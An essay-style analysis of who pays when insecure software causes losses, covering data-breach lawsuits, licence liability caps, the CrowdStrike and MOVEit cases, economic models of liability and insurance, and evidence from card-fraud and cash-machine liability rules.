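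American states also pursue organisations that lose data. Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ* reports that three states settled for up to $10 million, or at most 75 cents a person, over a breach that affected 13.3 million people. Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach* reports that a children's health network and the company that managed its IT agreed to pay $2.7 million after two states accused them of lacking "common" security measures.

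### Why the software maker seldom pays

These companies paid because they held the data or looked after the systems that stored it. A software maker that hosts its customers' data can be in the same position. Blackbaud, which runs fundraising software for charities and schools, paid $49.5 million to American states in 2023 over a breach of its own servers, about 4.5% of its yearly revenue. A maker whose customers run the program on their own computers is much harder to hold liable. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes software developers in the United States as nearly immune from tort claims, meaning claims for wrongful harm that do not depend on a contract.

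The contract is the obstacle for a paying customer who wants to sue. A standard software licence supplies the program "as is", with no promise that it will work, excludes lost profits and caps what the maker owes, often at a year's fees. Providers of AI coding tools use similar terms. Under a one-year cap, a hotel that pays $3,000 a year for booking software and loses $40,000 in a breach would recover at most $3,000.

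American courts generally enforce licence terms that limit a software maker's liability. In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor had used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some customers. The Supreme Court of Washington State nevertheless upheld the licence term that limited damages to the price of the software. Many states will not let a contract excuse gross negligence or fraud, so customers with large losses try to prove one of those. Large customers can also negotiate a higher cap before they sign.

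Hotel guests never agreed to the licence, so its terms do not bind them, but the economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. Musser explains that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a general duty to take reasonable care, but no one has a general duty to avoid causing financial loss by accident. A patient who gets the wrong dose because of a faulty hospital program can therefore sue for negligence, while a clinic that loses a week's income because of the same program usually cannot and must rely on whatever its contract allows.

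The rule exists because courts fear "crushing liability" that bears no relation to the size of the mistake. One mistake in a widely used program can cause millions of people to lose money on the same day, and those people can pass their losses on to others. Without some limit, a two-person firm could owe billions for one careless line of code. But the rule also applies when the loss is modest and easy to foresee, as when hotel guests have to replace their cards.

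Courts disagree about how far the rule covers stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed employees to sue a hospital group that had lost their records, because it had required them to hand over the data and so had a duty to protect it. That year a federal appeals court threw out banks' claims against Schnuck Markets, a supermarket chain whose breach had forced them to replace customers' cards. The banks' only remedies were in the card networks' contracts.

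Pennsylvania's reasoning helps people sue an organisation that collected their data. It is less useful against a firm that only wrote the software, because that firm may never have held the data or known whose it was.

A victim also has to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other companies seek damages over those credit files. Under that reasoning, someone whose social security number criminals have copied but not yet used may not be able to sue for damages, and federal courts differ on whether the time such a person spends watching their accounts counts as a concrete injury.

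Plaintiffs who get past this point may still win very little money. Accellion sold a file-transfer product that attackers broke into in 2020 and 2021, exposing data belonging to its customers' customers. A federal judge in California let the victims sue as a group only for nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong without measuring a loss. According to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*, the victims later hired a new damages expert, but the judge refused to change the order.

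Suing software makers is hard partly because losses are difficult to trace. A fraudster who opens a bank account in a patient's name might have bought details stolen in any of several breaches. Even when the breach is known, it may have resulted from a flaw in one firm's program, a weak password at another and a customer ignoring an alarm, and a court would have to divide the loss among all three parties.

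Most of these losses also involve a criminal, whom the victim can almost never find. Courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime. They make exceptions, for example when a landlord ignores an obvious danger to tenants, and it is hard to call hackers unforeseeable when security features exist to stop them. But Musser notes that courts are especially reluctant to impose a duty to prevent someone else's crime where the defendant would not be liable for causing the same harm directly. A software maker may not be liable in tort when its own bug wipes a customer's files, so it would be strange to hold it liable when a hacker uses the bug to wipe them.

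### Delta against CrowdStrike

The dispute over CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage lacks several of these complications, because no attacker was involved and Delta Air Lines had a direct contract with the company. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia state judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed most of the airline's claims to proceed. Delta estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million.

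CrowdStrike relies on the two barriers that remain. According to ch-aviation, it argued that Georgia law did not permit Delta's tort claims and that the subscription agreement had authorised it to update the airline's systems. Its lawyer, quoted by 2LT International News, expected the court to reject the case or limit damages to a few million dollars. An award of $5 million would cover 1% of Delta's net loss.

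Delta therefore has to show more than ordinary carelessness. It claims gross negligence, alleging that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. It also claims computer trespass, arguing that CrowdStrike had promised not to install an unauthorised "back door". In May 2025 Ellerbe found both claims strong enough to continue, in a ruling that AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes at length. At that stage a judge reads the allegations in the plaintiff's favour, so the ruling established only that Delta could try to prove them. The case then moved towards discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, and then trial.

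Even here, it is hard to trace the loss. Delta recovered more slowly than other American airlines, and CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help. If a court agreed, CrowdStrike might owe only for the first day or two. Delta also faces a class action from passengers who say it wrongly refused them full refunds, so it may have to pay for the outage whether or not CrowdStrike does.

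Lawsuits may not show all the compensation paid for an outage. An insurer has told a federal court in Illinois that it owes United Airlines nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has a financial interest in making that claim.

### MOVEit

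Organisations use MOVEit, a program made by Progress Software, to send large files. In May 2023 a criminal gang used a previously unknown vulnerability in it to steal files from customers' own servers. The security firm Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organisations and 90 million people affected. The flaw was the same type as the one in the search box in the booking example. No patch existed when the theft began, so customers could not have avoided it by updating promptly.

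Federal courts have gathered the lawsuits over the MOVEit data breach before one judge in Massachusetts, who is using a few of them as test cases. Law360's listing for *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* includes six settlements between August 2024 and April 2026, totalling $31.4 million. Organisations that used MOVEit or handled data sent through it paid all six.

| Who settled | Amount |
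|---|---|
| National Student Clearinghouse | $9.95 million |
| Nuance Communications (owned by Microsoft) | $8.5 million |
| Cadence Bank | $5.25 million |
| Arietis Health | $2.8 million |
| Bank of America and EY | $2.5 million |
| A family-owned bank in Nebraska | $2.4 million |

Nuance's settlement comes to less than $8.50 for each of more than a million patients. Bank of America and EY will pay about $12.50 for each of nearly 200,000 people. Both amounts are before lawyers' fees.

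In December 2024 the judge refused to end the litigation, and in mid-2025 she allowed negligence and several other claims to proceed against both Progress and its customers. This is an exception to the usual pattern, in which the barriers defeat a claim at the outset. But Progress Software (2026) reports that, after a further ruling in January 2026, the court has dismissed 23 of the 33 test claims in whole or in part. The remaining dispute is over whether the victims may sue as a class, and the written arguments on this were due to run into the last quarter of 2026. That decision matters because hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to recover a few dollars alone. In mid-2026 the company did not expect the litigation to end within a year, and none of the government investigations had led to enforcement action.

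The attack has cost Progress Software little so far. In the quarter to February 2026, the company spent $1.4 million responding to it, after insurance, compared with $50.5 million on product development and revenue of $247.8 million. A large judgment would raise the cost substantially, and the response spending excludes any loss of goodwill. Three years after the attack, the company reported that it was keeping 99–100% of its annual recurring revenue from existing customers, but MOVEit is only a small part of its business, so this is weak evidence about whether MOVEit's customers stayed.

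### The SEC against SolarWinds

In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence officers had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers had downloaded an infected update. The attackers then broke into a much smaller number of chosen targets, including nine American federal agencies.

In October 2023 the SEC took the unusual step of suing SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud, arguing that they had misled investors about weaknesses the company knew of. Because the case depended on what the company had said, not on defects in its software, it avoided the licence terms and the economic loss rule. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claim that weak security broke the rules on accounting controls, but kept the claim about a description of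 the company's security practices on its website. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring the same case again.

SolarWinds had earlier agreed to pay $26 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who said they had bought shares at a price that concealed the risk. The money did not go to the customers whose networks the attackers had entered. Even if the SEC had won, companies would have learned to be careful about describing their security, and they could have responded by improving it or by publishing less about it.

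### When the customer is the government

Under the US False Claims Act, software sellers have had to pay for weak security even when nobody showed that an attacker had exploited it. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee or other insider who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually 15% to 30%.

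Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, settled a case over the security of its software for $9.8 million in July 2025. The US Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company had sold federal agencies machines whose software had vulnerabilities, had lacked an adequate programme for securing that software, and had falsely said that it met recognised security standards. Illumina did not admit the allegations. The former manager who brought the case received $1.9 million. Cisco settled a similar case over video-surveillance software for $8.6 million in 2019.

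The Act works because the government can claim that it overpaid for software that was less secure than promised. Unlike a plaintiff in a negligence suit, it does not have to find a breach, trace stolen data or show that the seller is responsible for what a criminal did. The seller's disclaimer is also little help against a charge of fraud. The reward for insiders helps too, because an employee who has read the internal test results can tell how secure a program is, while buyers cannot.

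But the hotel and the clinic cannot use the False Claims Act, and a seller that promises nothing about security has made no false statement to be sued over. Illumina paid about 0.2% of its yearly revenue, so the payment itself is no more of a deterrent than a European fine. Managers probably worry more about triple damages and the chance that an unhappy colleague will report the company.

### Who has a reason to be careful

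Equifax could have prevented its breach by installing an existing patch, so the law put the cost on the firm that could have avoided it most cheaply. In the MOVEit case that firm was Progress, because one correction to its code would have protected every customer, while each customer could only limit the damage, for instance by deleting old files. Yet the customers have paid the settlements so far. In principle they could recover the money from Progress, and the Massachusetts litigation includes one such claim by a customer and another by an insurer, but both face the same barriers as everyone else's claims.

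The booking firm's exposure to lawsuits depends on where its software runs. Because it hosts the data itself, guests and patients would have a reasonable chance of a settlement. If each breach led to a settlement of $2.5 million, the size of Bank of America and EY's, the firm's own loss per breach would rise from $2 million to $4.5 million. Its best level of security spending would rise from $50,000 a year to $100,000, still below the $250,000 that would be best for everyone, and the yearly chance of a breach would fall from 5% to 3.3%. If the firm instead sold the same program for hotels and clinics to install on their own computers, guests and patients would sue the hotels and clinics, and the licence would cap what those customers could recover from the firm. The threat of lawsuits would then give the firm almost no reason to spend more than $50,000.

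## How liability rules change spending on security

Under today's law, the booking firm spends much less on security than would be best. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, built the standard model of how a firm would respond to other liability rules. The model covers accidents of every kind, and much of the economic work on software liability builds on it or disputes its assumptions.

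### Care under three rules

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, supposes that a firm spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. This is the Gordon–Loeb calculation with everyone's losses in place of the firm's own. For the booking firm, h is $18 million and the sum is smallest when x is $250,000.

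With no liability, the firm counts only its own $2 million loss, but it still spends $50,000 to protect itself. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) therefore go too far in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* when they write that without liability software makers have "no incentive to enhance quality control".

Under strict liability, the firm pays for all $18 million of harm, so the level of security spending that is best for the firm is also best for everyone, and it spends $250,000. A court only has to determine how much harm the breach did, not how much security would have been sensible.

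Under negligence, the firm pays for other people's losses only if it spent less than due care required, so the court must decide what due care was. American lawyers often explain due care with the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L), or B < PL.

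For the booking firm, raising spending from $150,000 to $250,000 costs $100,000 and prevents $150,000 of expected harm, so the firm owes that extra care. Raising it again to $400,000 costs another $150,000 and prevents only $100,000 of expected harm, so the firm does not owe that further step. A court has to compare such steps one at a time. If it compared $400,000 only with spending nothing, the full amount would look justified because it prevents $1.6 million of expected harm, even though the last $150,000 costs more than the harm it prevents.

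Suppose the court sets due care at $250,000. A firm that spends that much still expects to lose $33,333 from its own share of any breach, for a total of $283,333 a year. A firm that spends less must also pay for everyone else's losses, which brings its expected cost to at least $550,000 a year. So the firm complies, and negligence produces the same spending as strict liability. But the remaining expected harm to others, about $267,000 a year, falls on the firm under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

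### A firm with too little to lose

The two rules stop being equivalent when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the harm. Suppose the firm is worth $8 million, so a breach can cost it no more than that. Under strict liability, it then acts as if the harm were $8 million and spends $150,000 on security.

A negligence standard that requires $250,000 of security spending still leads the same firm to comply. Complying costs it $283,333 a year, as before. If it ignores the standard, its best choice is to spend $150,000 and face a 2.5% chance of losing $8 million, for an expected total of $350,000. Complying costs less, even though the firm has only $8 million to lose, because it removes all liability.

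| Rule | Yearly security spending, firm able to pay in full | Yearly security spending, firm worth $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Negligence, with due care set at $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The advantage holds only while the firm has at least about $5.6 million to lose. Below that, ignoring the standard is cheaper than meeting it, and spending drops abruptly from $250,000 to under $120,000. A two-person software company with a widely used product probably has much less to lose than the equivalent threshold for its own risks.

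### How much software, and who installs the patches

The harm software does depends on the amount of risky activity as well as the care taken. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) added the amount of activity to the analysis of liability. A driver who always drives carefully owes nothing under negligence, so has no financial reason to consider the remaining risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip.

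If the booking firm meets the negligence standard, its price does not include the $267,000 of harm it still expects to cause other people each year, or about $267 for each of its 1,000 customers. If that harm falls on guests and patients, a hotel that values the software at $100 more than its price will buy it, even though the purchase does more harm than good. Strict liability would add the $267 to the price.

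When the harm falls on the hotels themselves, the result depends on how well they understand the risk. Hotels that know the average risk of booking software count it as part of the cost and buy the right amount for that level of risk. Without liability, makers still take too little care, because hotels can't tell safer software from riskier software (the lemons problem). Hotels that underestimate the risk buy too much software under a negligence rule. They also won't pay extra for a warranty they think they don't need, which may help explain why "as is" licences survive.

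American courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Software is certainly not uncommon, but Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that strict liability should not be limited to uncommon activities.

The model assumes that a firm pays for care on each unit it sells, as a restaurant does on each meal, but a software maker pays once to secure code that all its customers share. If the booking firm had ten times as many customers and ten times as much harm at stake, its best spending would be about $900,000, or $90 per customer instead of $250. A court that required the same total spending from every maker would therefore demand too much from small makers and too little from large ones.

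Customers can also prevent harm by installing patches. Suppose the hotels run the program on their own computers, and that installing patches costs a hotel $200 a year in staff time and prevents $500 of expected loss. If the maker must compensate the hotel in full whether or not it installs them, the hotel saves $200 by not doing so. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a customer who failed to take due care recovers nothing. With that defence, both sides take care. An ordinary negligence rule also works, because a hotel that expects the maker to be careful expects to bear its own losses, and so installs the patches.

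Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both the maker and the customer to choose the right amount of activity as well as the right amount of care, because each would have to bear the whole loss. A fine can do this if the maker pays the state for the harm and the customers bear their own losses.

Hotel guests and hospital patients cannot install patches, so when a hotel or hospital leaves a flaw unpatched, they are victims of both the software maker and the institution. Strict liability would divide the loss between the two, and each would spend too little on security because it would bear only part of a loss it could have prevented. Negligence works better here because either one, if careless, bears the whole loss when the other has taken due care.

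### What weakens these results

Courts may misjudge due care. If a court sets the standard for the booking firm too low, at $100,000, the firm will spend that and no more. If it sets the standard too high, the firm will comply up to about $530,000, more than twice the best level of $250,000. Beyond that point, the firm does better to spend $250,000 and pay damages for negligence. A firm that cannot predict the court's standard tends to spend more than due care requires, to be safe. These errors seem likely for software, since few firms can estimate what their own precautions achieve.

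Many breaches never lead to a payment because nobody discovers them or can trace the losses. If victims recover after only one breach in four, strict liability costs the firm an average of $6 million per breach, including its own $2 million loss, and it spends about $123,000 on security. The firm would still comply with a negligence standard, but only narrowly, since complying costs $283,333 a year and ignoring the standard costs about $296,000. The standard can fail when the firm has limited assets and victims often go uncompensated. If the firm is worth $8 million and victims recover half the time, it does best to ignore the standard and spend about $108,000.

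Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for the cases in which a firm escapes liability. If victims recover damages after one breach in four, the firm should pay four times the harm in those cases. The booking firm would then owe $64 million, which it could not pay because it is worth $8 million.

Uncertainty about the cause has a similar effect. Courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If a patient's stolen details could equally have come from any of four breaches, each company is only 25% likely to be responsible, so none of them pays. Courts have sometimes made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss, which would restore the incentive here.

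Victims may also choose not to sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident that does $100 of harm is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so victims don't sue and injurers have no incentive to spend the dollar. If victims were willing to sue, injurers would take care, and the total expected cost would be $4 instead of $100.

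Shavell cites American estimates that delivering a dollar to a victim through a lawsuit costs a dollar or more in legal fees, time and court expenses. At that rate, the net saving from moving the booking firm from no liability to strict liability would be about $133,000 a year instead of $400,000. A negligence rule should produce fewer claims, because a careful firm has a defence, but each claim costs more because the court must examine how careful the firm was.

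### Models made for software

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, built a model in which customers who do not install patches put other customers at risk, as unpatched computers did when NotPetya spread. They compared three policies. Under loss liability, the maker compensates customers for losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before a patch exists. Under patch liability, the maker pays some or all of customers' costs of testing and installing patches. Under a security standard, the government sets a minimum level of security for the software.

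Loss liability did worst in the model. It can raise both security and welfare when zero-day attacks are rare, but it is ineffective when they are common. According to Terrence August's summary of the model, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, this is because the maker may invest more in security but also raises its price to reduce the number of customers it might have to compensate, and the loss from fewer people using the software usually outweighs the gain in security.

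Shavell favors a similar price rise. He assumes that sellers compete and charge no more than their costs, so adding the expected harm to the price brings it to the right level. A maker with market power already charges more than its costs, and a further rise drives away customers who should have the product. Whether the price rise helps therefore depends on how much competition a maker faces. The loss liability that August and Tunca study compensates only the software's users, so their conclusion leaves open whether a maker should pay for the losses of other people, such as hotel guests.

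Government standards worked best when zero-day attacks were rare. When they were common and patching was fairly cheap, the best policy was for the maker to pay part of the patching cost, for example by giving discounts to customers who patched promptly. Standards help less in that setting because customers cannot remove the risk by patching and so use less of the software. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Who Should be Responsible for Software Security?*, quotes this part of the analysis as troubling and disputes the paper's definition of a zero-day attack.

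*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay, 2011) also models a monopolist, and compares liability with the release of patches. Whether liability works depends mainly on how much losses differ between customers, probably because one price cannot reflect many different losses. If every customer expects the same loss, the price likely reflects it already, and liability mostly transfers money between the seller and its customers. Releasing patches can help however much losses differ, as long as patches are cheap either to write or to install.

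Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, distinguished between spending to make attacks less likely and spending to look for bugs after release and warn customers before attackers find the bugs. When a software maker is liable for all the damage, it spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on finding bugs and warning customers, partly because customers pay for the precautions they take after a warning. In Lam's model, the best policy combines a security standard with liability for part of the damage.

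The three models differ in their details, but in none of them is it always best to make the maker pay for every loss. All three simplify heavily. Lam's model, for example, leaves out prices and assumes that courts and customers can see how much the maker spends on security.

### Insurance between the law and the firm

Insurers pay many of the losses that a liability rule would shift from software users to software makers. A business that uses software can buy cyber insurance for its own breach costs, and a software maker can buy technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance against claims by its customers.

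Insurance doesn't have to weaken a firm's incentive to take care. If an insurer could see how much the booking firm spent on security and set the premium to match the risk, a fully insured firm under strict liability would still spend $250,000, because each extra dollar up to that point would save more than a dollar in premiums and its own losses. If the premium were the same whatever the firm did, the firm would go back to spending $50,000. A firm worth $8 million might not buy full cover, because it would be paying to insure $10 million of losses that it could never pay itself. Compulsory insurance would therefore help only if insurers could tell careful firms from careless ones.

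Insurers often cannot assess a buyer's security closely, or do not try. Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, notes that a small business can get an automated quote for cyber insurance by giving its revenue, industry and web address. Insurers that look more closely usually ask about two-factor login, prompt patching and software that watches for malicious activity. Gandal and colleagues linked the first two to fewer incidents, so enforcing them would probably help. But competition for customers limits what insurers can demand, and these requirements cover the buyer's network, not the code it has bought. Woods, who also works for a cyber insurer, warns against expecting insurers to supervise software makers effectively. He calls for studies of whether technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance changes how software makers work.

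Insurers can also usually sue whoever caused a loss after paying the customer's claim, a right called subrogation, but software contracts often waive it. Ace American Insurance brought such a claim against Accellion, the maker of a hacked file-transfer product, after paying a policyholder's claim that included a $2 million ransom and $375,000 in expenses. Accellion replied that it owed at most the customer's fees, about $42,000, and they settled without any payment.

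Woods proposes to make such waivers invalid and to stop makers from paying less because the victim had insurance. He argues that insurers have evidence other plaintiffs lack, because they can compare customers who use a product with those who don't. If users of one product were three times as likely as other customers to make a claim, a court might assign two-thirds of their losses to its maker. Woods calls that calculation naive, since the product's users may differ in other ways.

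Software poses a harder problem for insurers because the same flaw can hit every customer at once. Suppose each of 1,000 hotels has a 5% chance a year of losing $16,000. The average total loss is $800,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the total will hardly ever exceed $1.2 million, and an insurer can plan for that. If one flaw exposes all the hotels, there is a 95% chance each year of no loss and a 5% chance of losing $16 million. For this reason, Woods expects a harsh liability regime to push insurers out of the market, as pollution liability once did.

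### Insurers write AI out of their policies

In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) describes the fear that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. Older insurance policies often covered losses from AI because they didn't exclude it. For example, according to the law firm Fenwick, technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies could cover liability for software errors whether or not AI was involved.

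That began to change in 2025, when the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion is meant for policies covering directors, fiduciaries, and errors and omissions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard American policy wording, released three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Their definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any model that is trained on data and can create content, including code.

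*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, cautions in the article that an exclusion can be filed without being applied. Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so they matter more to the maker of a faulty hospital program than to a firm that loses card numbers. Berkley's exclusion applies to the errors and omissions cover that a software maker would rely on.

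Kenneally also classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard security controls did not apply to 329 of them. Many AI incidents, such as an invented legal citation, involve no attacker, so the figure is poor evidence about whether those controls stop break-ins.

New specialist policies fill part of the gap. One, from Testudo, covers businesses that use other companies' AI systems but not the firms that develop or modify those systems, which Testudo considers already covered by technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. The insurer AXA XL has named four ways AI might cause a loss, including an outage at a critical AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that AXA XL has not said which policy would pay for each.

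An insurance exclusion for code written by AI can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to secure that code, depending on how the insurer priced the old policy. Suppose strict liability applies, the booking firm is worth $8 million, and its insurer stops covering code written by AI. If the old policy charged a flat premium, the firm's security spending would rise from $50,000 to $150,000, because its own money would be at risk. If the old premium fell as security improved, spending would drop from $250,000 to $150,000. In both cases, the guests, patients and customers would recover at most $6 million of their $16 million in losses after a breach.

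## What happened where liability was moved

No country has long experience of holding software makers liable for insecure code. The nearest evidence comes from card payments, cash machines, data breaches, light aircraft and medical implants. In each, a law, a court or a contract changed who paid for losses, or how likely they were to pay.

### Card fraud in shops

Before October 2015, the bank that issued an American payment card generally bore the loss if a criminal copied the card and used the copy in a shop. A chip makes a card very hard to copy because it generates a new code for each purchase, but the shop needs a terminal that can read it. A shop that bought such a terminal was paying to prevent losses that the bank would have borne.

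In 2011 and 2012 the American card networks announced a new rule. From 1 October 2015, a shop that could not read a customer's chip card would bear the loss from fraud on it. The bank would still pay if both it and the shop had adopted chips, or if neither had. Fuel stations had until October 2020. Chip transactions rose from less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

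The effect on fraud was less clear. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports Mastercard's own figure of a 54% drop in the year to April 2016 at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chips. Criminals could take copied cards to other shops, so the figure doesn't show how fraud changed across the country.

The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, calculated national debit card fraud rates. It separated Visa, Mastercard and Discover, which traditionally asked for a signature, from smaller networks that began with cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN.

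| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards: Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Counterfeit cards: PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards: Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards: PIN networks | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

On the three large networks, counterfeit fraud dropped to 6.6 cents by 2017, then climbed back. One likely reason for the rise is that criminals made copies with deliberately damaged chips, so terminals read the magnetic stripe instead. Fraud with lost and stolen cards nearly tripled because a chip does not show who is holding the card. Many other countries adopted chips and PINs together, and in Australia and France counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

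These are comparisons over time, with no group of shops exempt from the new rule. Card copying may have been growing anyway, in which case the rule prevented a rise that does not appear in the table. The change in who paid is clearer. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change, and expected this to fade as more of them installed terminals. On the three large networks it had not faded by 2021, when merchants lost 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person spending and banks lost 4.3 cents.

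In many countries, online card fraud surged as soon as chips made fraud in shops harder. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports no such surge in the United States. On the three large networks, online fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, and then by about two cents in each of the next two-year periods. Hayashi suggests that criminals had little reason to move online while fraud in shops was still easy, and that American firms already had better tools against online fraud than firms in other countries had when those countries adopted chips.

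The total still grew, because online debit spending on these networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. At the loss rates Hayashi calculates, merchants' online losses rose from about $360 million a year to $2.4 billion. Merchants generally bear online fraud losses, but they can pass them to the bank by using 3D Secure, which adds a check of the buyer's identity. Few American merchants adopted it, so avoiding liability was apparently not enough of an incentive, perhaps because the extra step puts buyers off.

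The card rule was easy to apply because it named one precaution, anyone could check whether a shop had taken it, and the networks charged each loss to the right party without going to court. A few software precautions are similar. For example, a rule could charge a maker for losses from stolen passwords if its product did not offer two-factor login. But no single precaution makes code secure, and a rule that names one encourages attackers to look for a way round it.

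### Disputed cash withdrawals

After a court believed a customer over a bank's experts, the US Federal Reserve required banks to refund every disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. In Britain at the time, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes a British bank clerk who issued himself a second card for the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe her when she complained, and she learned the truth only because the clerk confessed. Another bank dropped its rule that two employees must jointly control unissued cards and PINs, and its losses rose tenfold.

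The British rule also led banks to misread evidence of theft by their own staff. These thefts usually showed up as withdrawals near the victim's home, which the banks took as proof that the customer had been careless. *Liability and Computer Security*, also by Anderson, argues that many security systems serve at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk.

American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security than European banks, and Anderson judged that they spent the money more effectively. False claims by customers cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. If the comparison is right, putting the loss on the banks gave them a reason to find out which precautions worked.

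The evidence is a survey of cases and does not include fraud rates for matched banks. Anderson was also advising the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against British banks and building societies. Fraud also depended on technology. Italy had the worst card forgery, at almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover, partly because its machines were not connected to the banks' computers.

The contrast is still relevant to software because the American rule changed who had to prove what happened. The booking firm has logs and source code that a hotel guest lacks. A rule that made the firm prove that a breach was not its fault would cover many losses that victims cannot trace. It would be harsher on a maker whose customers run the program themselves, because that maker may know no more about a customer's network than the victim does.

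### Breach notification and safe harbours

All 50 American states now require organisations to tell people when their personal data has been exposed. These laws do not make anyone pay for the harm, but they make breaches harder to hide and losses easier to trace. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, while states were adopting the laws at different times, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so the reduction was at most about 2% of that total.

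Later work suggests that the details of a breach notification law matter more than its existence. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes Aniket Kesari's comparison of states' rates of reported identity theft since 2000. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator lowered the rate by about 10%. Laws that also required notice of low-risk breaches raised it by 4%, though people who receive more warnings may just be more likely to report thefts. Giving victims a right to sue had only a small effect, probably because they struggle to prove injury and damages.

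Supporters of breach notification expect firms to improve their security for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for that loss after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the DIY chain Home Depot in 2014. They used 20 weeks of debit-card sales data from 302 stores. Customers could easily switch from 188 of these stores because the rival chain Lowe's had a shop within three miles, while the other 114 had no rival that close. Sales and visits at the two groups of stores did not diverge after the news of the theft.

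The sales estimate is imprecise enough that the method could have missed a 10% fall. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method also captures only customers who went to Lowe's, and the data end about ten weeks after the news. Still, this case gives little support to the idea that angry shoppers will keep retailers careful. If notification reduces identity theft, it more likely does so through victims watching their accounts and regulators watching firms.

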